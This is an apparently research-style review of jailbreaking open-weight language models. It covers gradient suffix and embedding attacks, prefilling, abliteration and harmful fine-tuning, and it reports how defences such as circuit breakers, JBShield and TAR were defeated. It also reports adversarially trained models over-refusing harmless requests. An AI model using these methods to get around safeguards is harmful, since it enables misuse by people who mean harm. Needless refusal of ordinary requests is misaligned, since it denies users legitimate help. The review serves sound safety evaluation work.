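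These figures are the best recent evidence against easy transfer, but they don't measure refusal. Developers may train agents to ignore instructions planted in documents, whatever those instructions say, and a model could be better at this than at refusing harmful requests. Also, all the text came from one small model, although earlier work had suggested using several.

Tests of refusal jailbreaks have mostly targeted older models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo for a universal suffix optimised on Vicuna, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Gemini Flash, the newer being Gemini 2. The test set included the 25 requests used to make the suffix, which probably raised the success rates. Papers have reported high rates on GPT-3.5 for three years, but these results are weak evidence about current services.

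*SALSA* (2026) reports more success on GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. The researchers trained a generator on suffixes that had worked on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and used it to produce new ones. With 100 suffixes per request, it succeeded on 45% of requests, compared with 22% for the better of two versions of an earlier generator. With that many attempts, each suffix may have had only a very small chance of working. A hosted service might notice someone sending the same harmful request 100 times with a different nonsense suffix each time.

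No one appears to have published tests of transferred refusal jailbreaks on the leading closed models of late 2025 or 2026. Results on closed services would also be hard to interpret. Meade and colleagues played down their own GPT results because OpenAI could have patched the models against known suffixes, and because outsiders don't know what filters and system prompts a service uses. An attack might fail because a filter blocked it, or succeed and then stop working a week later.

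The existing tests may also underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could do, because their source models were small or several years old and none of the suffixes came from the agent-written search algorithms of 2026. Larger, newer open-weight models might be better stand-ins for closed ones, particularly if their developers trained them on a closed model's answers.

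## Can a model be trained to resist an attacker who has its gradients?

Filters and account bans don't protect a model that an attacker has downloaded, so any protection has to be built into the parameters before release. Training can make a model much harder to jailbreak with text, though it usually makes the model somewhat less useful. But nobody has shown that any of the methods below stops an attack that can change the embedding vectors without limit.

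### Defences outside the parameters

GCG suffixes usually look like nonsense, so a simple defence is to reject improbable text. A perplexity filter runs a language model over the user's message and computes:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(token) over all the tokens)

If the model gives every token of an ordinary request a probability of 1 in 20, the request's perplexity is 20. A garbled string whose tokens each get a probability of 1 in 50,000 has a perplexity of 50,000. A filter with a perplexity limit of 1,000 would accept the request and reject the string.

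The filter works less well when the attacker knows about it. Derya and Sunar note that attackers can get past it by optimising for fluent text, and Boreiko and colleagues' variant of GCG got past a similar filter with little difficulty. Someone running the model privately can leave the filter out because it is a separate program.

The same is true of system prompts that tell the model to be safe, and even of detectors that read its activations, since these also run alongside the model without changing it.

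### Training on the worst input

Adversarial training changes the parameters by attacking the model during training and teaching it to respond well anyway. In its standard form, the developer looks for parameters that solve this problem:

minimise over parameters: average over examples of [ maximum over allowed changes of loss(input + change, wanted answer) ]

The inner part finds the most damaging change to each input, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage. Suppose a developer wants the model to refuse to write a limerick and is choosing between two sets of parameters.

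| Input | Loss with parameters A | Loss with parameters B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Request with suffix 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Request with suffix 2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

Ordinary refusal training uses only the plain request, so it would favour A. Adversarial training would favour B, because B's worst loss is 0.8 and A's is 3.0. With suffix 2, A refuses about 5% of the time and B about 45%. B is slightly worse on the plain request, and real adversarial training often has a similar trade-off.

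A developer can't list every adversarial suffix, so training alternates between attacking the model and updating it. The attack finds a bad input for the current parameters, the update lowers the loss on that input, and the attack starts again on the updated model. Each search has to use little enough compute to be repeated thousands of times, which is difficult with GCG.

R2D2, a method introduced with HarmBench, still trained a model on GCG suffixes but reduced the computation by running only a few GCG steps at a time. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the suffixes with small changes to the embeddings of the request. They limited each change to a fraction of the average embedding's length and used the gradient to find the change that made a harmful answer most likely. They then applied that change and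 trained the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

R2D2 uses 5 GCG steps to generate each adversarial example. Each step takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass, so each example takes 2,570 passes. An embedding attack takes 10 steps of one forward and one backward pass each, or 20 passes in total. R2D2 therefore uses about 128 times as many passes. Because a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, the difference in computation is closer to 86-fold.

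R2D2 used 166 million passes in total during training. Xhonneux and colleagues used 234,000 for one version of their method, CAT, and 553,000 for another, CAPO. Part of this gap is because R2D2 ran its attack on 64,000 training examples and CAT on only 6,240.

### Robustness and over-refusal

CAT mixes the adversarial examples with ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. CAPO instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The researchers attacked the trained models with GCG and with PAIR, which rewrites the request. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, and with 40 harmless requests.

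| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B with embedding training | 5% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
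| Zephyr-7B with R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |

Training on embedding attacks evidently made the models harder to attack with text. Training Gemma-2B with CAPO but without the attacks lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 points with them, so the improvement came from the adversarial examples and not just from more training on refusals.

The protection was less consistent against PAIR, which still succeeded on 77.5% of requests with Mistral after CAT. A rewritten request can be far from the original in embedding space, while the training covered only small changes. The success rates are also imprecise, since each comes from 40 requests and a single request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

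The last column shows a drawback that standard tests had missed. R2D2's model answered fewer than half of the harmless requests, and Phi-3-mini with CAT answered only 65%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?" Most of the harmful requests in its training data were direct commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse commands in general.

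Usefulness tests often leave out the labels that chat software puts around a message, so they can miss a model's refusals of harmless questions. When the researchers included the labels in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, R2D2's model refused 308 of 5,700 questions, Zephyr with embedding training refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

Learning to recognise a style of request can also make a model look safer than it is. When the researchers politely reworded the harmful requests, with no other attack, 12.5% succeeded on R2D2's model and 15% on Mistral with CAT. A developer who tested only direct commands would have missed these failures.

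The models also remained vulnerable to larger changes to their embeddings. They resisted attacks within the limit used in training better than the original models did, but when Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit, the loss on the harmful opening fell to zero for every model. An attacker who runs the model privately has no reason to stay within the limit. The researchers didn't report what the models wrote after the opening. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) had asked whether anyone could safeguard open models against embedding attacks, given that a decade of research on images hadn't solved the same problem.

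### Attacking the activations during training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed the activations between a model's layers instead of the text, and trained the model to refuse despite the change. They expected this to generalise better because deeper layers represent more abstract features. A role-play prompt and an adversarial suffix have little in common as text, but they might have similar effects on the activations that lead to a refusal, so training on that effect could protect against both.

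They changed the activations at four layers, with a separate limit for each layer, and only at the positions of the request. As in Xhonneux and colleagues' method, the attack targeted a particular harmful answer. They combined this with refusal training and embedding attacks, and tested the result on Llama-3-8B.

| | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
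| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG after many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Extra refusal training accounted for most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling. The adversarial part of the training helped most against PAIR, where refusal training alone had made the model more vulnerable. The full training lowered the MMLU score by about two and a half points and caused almost no over-refusal. The table has no column for embedding attacks alone, so it doesn't show how much the latent attacks added.

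The researchers made a fuller comparison on Llama 2. Training with both kinds of attack took nine times as many passes as refusal training, and so did training with embedding attacks alone. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training. The model trained with both kinds of attack answered 96.2% of harmless requests, compared with 94.4% for the model trained with embedding attacks alone and 97.6% for the original model.

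Sheshadri and colleagues warn that in some cases most of the answers their automated judge flagged may have been harmless, so the true attack success rates could be lower. But their jailbreak tests didn't include any embedding attacks, and they could still jailbreak the model by hand.

Later work has mostly refined this approach. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a method called MixAT adds some text attacks to the embedding attacks and takes about as long to run. The same paper cites evidence from Fu and colleagues that training on suffixes of one length can protect against much longer ones. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why embedding training helps against text attacks, but only analyses a simplified linear transformer. This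 work supports using embedding training against suffixes, a more modest goal than resisting unlimited changes to the vectors.

### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training teaches a model how to respond to attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead tried to make it unable to continue a harmful answer, whatever the attack. They trained a small set of added parameters with two losses:

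rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity between the new and original activations on harmful text)

retain loss = distance between the new and original activations on harmless text

Suppose the original model's activations while writing something harmful are (2, 0). Before training, the new model has the same activations, so the cosine similarity is 1. If training moves them to (0, 2), the similarity and the rerouting loss are both 0. The later layers now receive activations unrelated to those they need to continue the answer, and the output often becomes incoherent. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to where they were. Training gradually shifts weight from the rerouting loss to the retain loss.

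The first results were impressive. R2D2 appears here for comparison, and HarmBench's judge model classified the answers.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
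| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, which it was trained on, and much worse against everything else. Circuit breakers did well against attacks that weren't in their training data, and they lowered MT-Bench scores by less than 0.1. Refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% with Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% with Llama 3.

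In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) thought the results in the last row looked too good. In earlier research on images, attacks that could change the input without limit always succeeded, so a success rate of 10% or 16% suggested a weak attack. They found problems with the optimiser, which was very sensitive to its step size, and with the filler text that the vectors started from.

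Replacing the optimiser and the starting point, without tuning either, raised the attack's success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. Checking 20 answers per request instead of one raised both rates to 100%. A manual check of 20 of the answers judged harmful found one mistake, on a request for which other answers had succeeded.

The 100% success rate shows that a private attacker with enough attempts can get past circuit breakers. The same attack also scored 100% on three models without them, so this result can't show whether circuit breakers make the attack harder. They probably do, though much less than the first evaluation suggested. When measured on a single answer, the improved attack succeeded on 57.2% and 51.7% of requests with circuit breakers, while the weaker original attack had succeeded on 92.1% and 80.4% without them.

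Zou and colleagues called embedding attacks an unrealistically strong test of language models. Schwinn and Geisler agree about closed models, but any user can run these attacks on an open-weight model.

### How a defence can obstruct gradients

A gradient attack can fail because no damaging input exists or because the gradient doesn't lead to one. To illustrate the second case, suppose the attacker's loss is (x − 3)² and the attack starts at x = 1. The gradient is −4, so the attacker raises x and eventually reaches 3, where the loss is zero. Now suppose the defender rounds x to the nearest whole number before the model receives it. Moving from 1 to 1.1 no longer changes the loss, so the gradient is zero and the search stops. But x = 3 still gives a loss of zero, and an attacker can find it by trying a few whole numbers.

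Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem throughout research on image classifiers. Some defences used operations such as rounding, which make the gradient missing or wrong. Others added randomness, which made any single gradient misleading, or used so many steps of computation that the gradient became too large or too small to use. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on these effects. Attacks that worked around the effects defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

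Adversarial training was the main exception. A model trained with the best-known version still classified 47% of the images correctly under attack, even though attackers could follow its gradient normally.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be obstructing gradients:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them.
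- An attack that can change the input without limit doesn't reach 100%.
- Random guessing finds damaging inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

The first evaluation of circuit breakers showed the third sign, although a poorly chosen optimiser can produce the same result even when nothing obstructs the gradients. Xhonneux and colleagues checked their own models for this sign. Their unlimited attack reached zero loss, which suggests that training hadn't simply hidden the gradients.

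The signs can mislead when applied to language models. Dubey and colleagues found that random noise beat a gradient-based embedding attack on several models with no special defence, perhaps because the gradient attack overfitted. The third sign also applies only if some input could make the model produce the answer, and there may be no such input if the developer filtered the relevant knowledge out of the training data.

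A defence that shows none of these signs can still be unsound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it doesn't cover every way of obstructing gradients. They were concerned with defences that add random noise to the network.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

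Derya and Sunar attacked a more recent defence, JBShield, and then built a replacement. JBShield compares a prompt's activations with two directions, one associated with harmful subject matter and the other with jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if the activations match both directions strongly enough, and a second component then adjusts the activations to make the model behave safely. JBShield's creators reported that versions of GCG adapted to evade it had a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B.

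The new attack changed GCG's objective to weaken refusal and avoid detection at the same time. On HarmBench requests, it succeeded 53.4% of the time against JBShield's detector and 30.7% against the version that adjusts activations. When the researchers recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples and repeated the attack, the highest rates were 64.1% and 38.0%.

These percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no suffix. The search produced suffixes for 88 of the 100 requests in the main test, so the attack beat the detector on 47 requests and the full defence on 27. Those are still large numbers for a defence with a reported attack success rate of zero. Every suffix triggered the jailbreak signal, but none triggered the harmful-subject signal, so JBShield never flagged them. An attack that only weakened refusal succeeded 6.1% of the time, so a test can be very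 misleading if the attack ignores the detector.

The replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how strongly the activations point along the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. RTV compares the resulting 15 numbers with the usual patterns for plain harmless requests and plain harmful ones. The comparison accounts for how much each number normally varies, so a difference of 0.2 counts for more in a number that varies little. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both patterns. It doesn't flag plain harmful requests, because the model should refuse them anyway.

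With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 suffixes made to beat JBShield. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 81% of them. At the 5% setting, RTV caught fewer standard GCG prompts than JBShield (88% against 98%) and fewer PAIR prompts (58% against 77%), but JBShield had the advantage of calibration on examples of each attack.

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed an average of 514 steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. They argue that an attacker must weaken the refusal direction to get an answer but keep it looking normal to avoid RTV, and can rarely do both.

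That is a plausible reason for RTV to last longer than JBShield, but the test is fairly narrow. Most of the searches ran close to the 600-step limit, so a longer or better search might succeed more often. The successful ones took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that some requests are easier. The researchers tested one model and didn't try embedding attacks, which they acknowledge have defeated similar detectors. RTV doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can protect a hosted service but not a private copy.

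### Twelve defences and stronger attackers

Defences other than JBShield have also failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks defeated all 12 defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. Against Meta-SecAlign, the model that *Claudini*'s agent-written algorithms also defeated, the success rate rose from 2% under a fixed set of attacks to 96% under adaptive ones.

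The researchers could use four kinds of attack: gradient searches, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and people. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model repeatedly proposes prompts, receives scores based on the target model's responses, and has its parameters updated to propose better ones. This attack succeeded against circuit breakers on every HarmBench request the researchers tried. Part of the score was the probability the target model gave to a chosen harmful text, so the attack used output probabilities as well as finished answers, but it didn't need gradients. Circuit breakers can therefore fail against readable text as well as optimised vectors.

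Nasr and colleagues used GCG against only one defence, RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt to discourage harmful answers. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning 98%. They describe gradient attacks on text as unreliable and "brittle" because the attacker has to convert the result into tokens, and they generally recommend other methods. Their results show that adapting attacks to the defence matters, but not that gradients were decisive. Their criticism doesn't apply to embedding attacks, which skip the conversion.

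The study is less directly about open-weight jailbreaks than its headline result suggests. Ten of the 12 defences were for prompt injection, and only RPO and circuit breakers were for jailbreaks. Nine of the 12 were filters, prompts or other checks that someone running the model privately could leave out. None used the kind of embedding or latent adversarial training that Xhonneux, Sheshadri and their colleagues developed. Nasr and colleagues say adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only if it keeps generating new attacks as the model changes, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for. That fits the results for embedding training, which helped against attacks within its limit and failed against those outside it.

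### What a credible evaluation needs

Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Experiments can't prove this, so the value of a low attack success rate depends on how hard the researchers tried to raise it.

Researchers testing a defence should attack all of it, including any detector, and run the attack until more steps no longer help. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if someone could beat it with a day's work on a cluster of graphics cards. By that standard, making an attack take 13 times as many steps is useful but not enough. Checking that the same attack works on an undefended model also helps.

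Researchers should test a defence both with and without gradient-based attacks, in case it obstructs the gradients, and should also ask people to break it. In part of Nasr and colleagues' study, people defeated every defence they faced, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the people, because more than 500 took part and a single success by any of them counted. Even so, the search missed weaknesses that people found.

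For an open-weight model, the tests should include unbounded embedding attacks and leave out any protection that a private user could remove. Fine-tuning and direct edits to the parameters need separate tests, since a model could resist every optimised input and still stop refusing after a little training.

The attacker and the evaluator also need to use the same definition of success. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which made the target model likely to echo it but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. Researchers should also allow the same number of attack attempts against the defended and undefended models, as the circuit-breaker results show.

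Finally, the evaluation should measure refusals of harmless requests in the normal chat format, including requests worded like the harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would pass every test of attack success. R2D2, for example, resisted GCG almost perfectly but often refused to tell a story.

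## How much does releasing the parameters add to the threat?

Only someone who runs a model can change its embedding vectors at will, and no published training method has stopped an attacker who does so. Releasing a model's parameters may still be less risky than this evidence alone suggests, because the same attacker may have easier ways past the refusals and may be able to get similar help from a closed model or a search engine.

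### What the developer gives up

The argument that release adds to the threat runs as follows:

1. Anyone who downloads the parameters can search for jailbreaks for as long as their hardware allows, and nobody else sees the failed attempts.
2. They can leave out any safeguard that runs outside the model, such as a classifier.
3. They can use inputs that a text service would never accept, such as optimised vectors.
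4. They can change the parameters themselves.
5. The developer can't recall the copies, repair them or see what people do with them.
6. The developer therefore has to rely on protection inside the parameters, and a single successful attack can defeat that protection for good.

A toy calculation illustrates the advantage of unlimited attempts. Suppose each attempt on a hosted service has a 0.1% chance of working, and after each failure there is a 5% chance that the provider bans the account. The attacker then has only about a 2% chance of succeeding before the ban. Someone running the same model privately can make 5,000 attempts, with a 99% chance of at least one success. In practice, a banned attacker can open a new account, but doing so takes time and may leave a trace.

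Of the effects of releasing a model's parameters, the developer's loss of control lasts longest. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. Casper and colleagues give an example in their review of open technical problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

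A jailbreak for an open-weight model can also keep working indefinitely. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that one fixed piece of text worked on many requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek can train its next model to resist that text, but the copies of V4-Pro that people already have will remain vulnerable.

Monitoring also matters. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News noted that Anthropic could ban and report the accounts partly because it runs the model itself. The case supports the argument about oversight, but it also shows that people misuse closed models.

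Gradient attacks use the unlimited attempts and the freedom to submit vectors that come with released parameters. If an attacker can get the same answers by editing the parameters or by writing the start of the answer, releasing the parameters still adds to the threat, but gradient attacks contribute little to that increase.

### Writing the start of the answer

Prefilling needs neither gradients nor a search. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI tested it on 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an answer as a success only if two judge models both rated it strongly helpful.

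The researchers tried 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each, or 115 attempts per request. For nearly all of the large recent models, at least one attempt succeeded on almost every request. The most resistant model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, gave a harmful answer to 75% of requests. The best single kind of opening succeeded on about 32% of requests with that model, and on at least 74% with each of the five others in the main comparison.

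With 115 attempts, almost any attack would appear effective, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times without an opening. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests this way, so prefilling could have added little. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that refused most reliably, but the best kind of opening succeeded on more than 90% of requests, so the opening clearly made the difference for that model at least.

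Success depended much more on the wording of the prefilled opening than on the size of the model. Across six models, a general phrase of agreement succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests, compared with 73.7% for the best kind of opening. GCG has often done worse on larger models, but prefilling worked about equally well at every size in most of the model families that Struppek and colleagues compared.

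The answers weren't checked for correctness, and most of the requests were for general information that required little reasoning. The results are therefore limited as evidence of harm, because prefilling can make a model less capable. On GPT-OSS-120B, most of the prefilled openings that got past its refusals also lowered its score on a maths test, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 percentage points. The Qwen3-Next models lost little. An opening written specifically for GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests and lowered the maths score by only 4.8 points, so a little extra effort avoided most of the loss in capability.

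The most recent test used a much stronger model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the researchers began its answers with the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. That is the highest result, not an average, but the method worked in every area they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model's refusal of direct requests is evidently a poor guide to how it behaves when someone else controls the start of its answer.

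Prefilling doesn't always require the parameters. Some closed services let customers write the start of the answer, while others, including OpenAI's, reject such requests before they reach the model, according to TrendAI's *Sockpuppeting*. Unlike a developer that has released its parameters, the provider of a closed service can withdraw the option, or keep it and run a classifier over the answers.

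### Safeguards against fine-tuning

Someone who has the parameters can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by training the model so that later fine-tuning fails.

One such method, TAR, applies adversarial training to the parameters. In each round of training, the developer makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for a few steps, and measures how likely it has become to give them. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next copy will better resist this fine-tuning.

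SEAM instead tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It trains the model until the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and the gradient of the loss on ordinary answers point in opposite directions. Each fine-tuning step that lowers the loss on harmful answers then raises the loss on ordinary ones, and the attacker ends up with a model that complies but can't write a useful reply.

Both methods assume the attacker will fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests prefilling and abliteration instead. These are some of its results for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench and BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests.

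| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

Abliteration accounted for nearly all of the attacks' success. It defeated SEAM almost as easily as it defeated the unprotected model, because SEAM's defense works only against attackers who follow the gradient for harmful answers. Prefilling added little, which is consistent with FAR.AI's stronger results for it. Kuo and colleagues used one general opening phrase for every request, and general phrases did badly in FAR.AI's tests too.

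The figures for abliteration are generous because the researchers tried up to 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. They also reported results for fewer versions, chosen in advance using other requests. Against SEAM, a single version succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests but only 8% of HarmBench requests, and five versions raised the HarmBench rate to 90%. Repeated attempts therefore explain some of the success against SEAM, but an attacker needs only a few.

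TAR appears to be more resistant, but the evidence is inconsistent. Abliteration succeeded on 26% of BeaverTails requests in the main experiment and 83% in a later comparison that used the same base model. On HarmBench, its success rate is 33% in one of the paper's tables and 77% in another. TAR also degrades the model. The protected model scored 47.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 68.0% for the original, whereas abliterating the unprotected model lowered its score by only one point. Che and colleagues had similarly found that a TAR model wrote poorly. The protected model also complied with more HarmBench requests than the original before any attack.

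The safeguards did not do very well against fine-tuning itself either. In the later comparison, fine-tuning succeeded on 76.6% of requests with the unprotected model, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. When Kuo and colleagues combined TAR with their own training against simulated abliteration, the success rate fell to 43.0% for fine-tuning and 67.0% for abliteration. This was the best combination they found, but it would still fail to block a large share of requests.

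Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make undoing them laborious. The results for TAR and SEAM fit that view, but they also suggest that an attacker may not need to do that extra work.

An attacker with the parameters would therefore have little reason to start with GCG or an embedding attack. Schwinn and colleagues showed that an embedding attack can match a short round of fine-tuning, but prefilling is simpler than either. Abliteration changes the model once and works on every later request. Gradient attacks would still be useful against a model that withstood both prefilling and abliteration, or for producing text to try on a closed model.

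This weakens the claim that gradient jailbreaks make release dangerous. Release may still be dangerous, because abliteration needs access to a model's activations and parameters, just as GCG needs access to its gradients.

### Models with the refusals already removed

Many attackers won't need to edit a model themselves, because other people have published models that no longer refuse. In May 2026 the hosting platform Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 such "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News. A later search described by CBS News found more than 8,000.

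Financial Times journalists used one of the programs that automate the editing to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took them under ten minutes and no specialist hardware, according to their report, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The program's author told them that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

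These numbers show that supply has grown quickly, but they are a poor measure of misuse. The download figure is the author's own claim. One person or automated system can download a model many times, and a platform may list several versions of the same edited model. Many people may download these models because they are tired of having innocent questions refused.

Nobody can observe what most users do with the models, so the evidence of harm is anecdotal. WXXI News mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended one of the editing programs to someone planning scam calls. Both cases show interest from people who mean harm, but not that a model gave them anything they could use. The evidence is stronger for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight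 image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Edited models can also give better answers than prefilled ones. Struppek and colleagues compared the two on three models, using GPT-5.2 to judge clarity, completeness and depth. GPT-5.2 rated the abliterated model's answers higher in 85.8% of comparisons for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, but rated the prefilled answers higher in 86.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. An attacker who could download both the original and edited models could try each with little extra effort.

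When removing a model's refusals took an expert, a weak safeguard could still keep out everyone else. Now one competent person can remove them, and thousands of others can download the modified model.

### What the attacker could get elsewhere

A jailbreak success rate can't settle how much release adds to the threat, because the addition is a difference:

added risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't

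Suppose someone has a 30% chance of completing a harmful project with search engines and existing models, and a 32% chance with a newly released model. The release adds two percentage points, even if the new model's refusals fail every time. If the chances were 5% and 40%, the release would add 35 points, though the jailbreak's success rate could be the same.

How much releasing the parameters adds to the threat depends partly on how well closed models resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's July 2026 estimates of what it would cost to jailbreak four leading closed models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a factor of a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to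 break. An open-weight model of similar ability would save an attacker a good deal of money and effort compared with the first two. Its main advantages over Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would be privacy and the assurance that nobody could close the attacker's account or fix the weakness.

The web matters most as a baseline when a request asks for facts. A model that only repeats what a patient reader could find there saves time but may not enable anything new. It adds more if it can correct mistakes, adapt a method to the user's circumstances or carry out the work itself. Most jailbreak benchmarks don't separate these cases, because their judges assess whether an answer looks helpful rather than whether the user could have managed without it.

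The added risk therefore depends heavily on how capable the model is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Other estimates are longer, and the International AI Safety Report, which WXXI News cites, puts the gap at less than a year. With a four-month lag, abilities available only behind a provider's safeguards in January could be available without them in May.

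An average lag can hide larger gaps in particular skills. In an assessment published by NIST, the US and British governments' AI testing bodies tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that four closed models had already completed the whole attack, and that the best two did so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

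Kimi K3 also completed it at least once. The agencies concluded that the model can attack small and poorly defended business systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way into the network. Their test was easier than a real attack in some respects, since nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes the model as particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

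The strength of the jailbreak hardly matters for developing cyber exploits. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards allow it to help with this, so an attacker may not have to overcome any refusal. Releasing the parameters adds to the threat here because it lets someone use a capable model without supervision.

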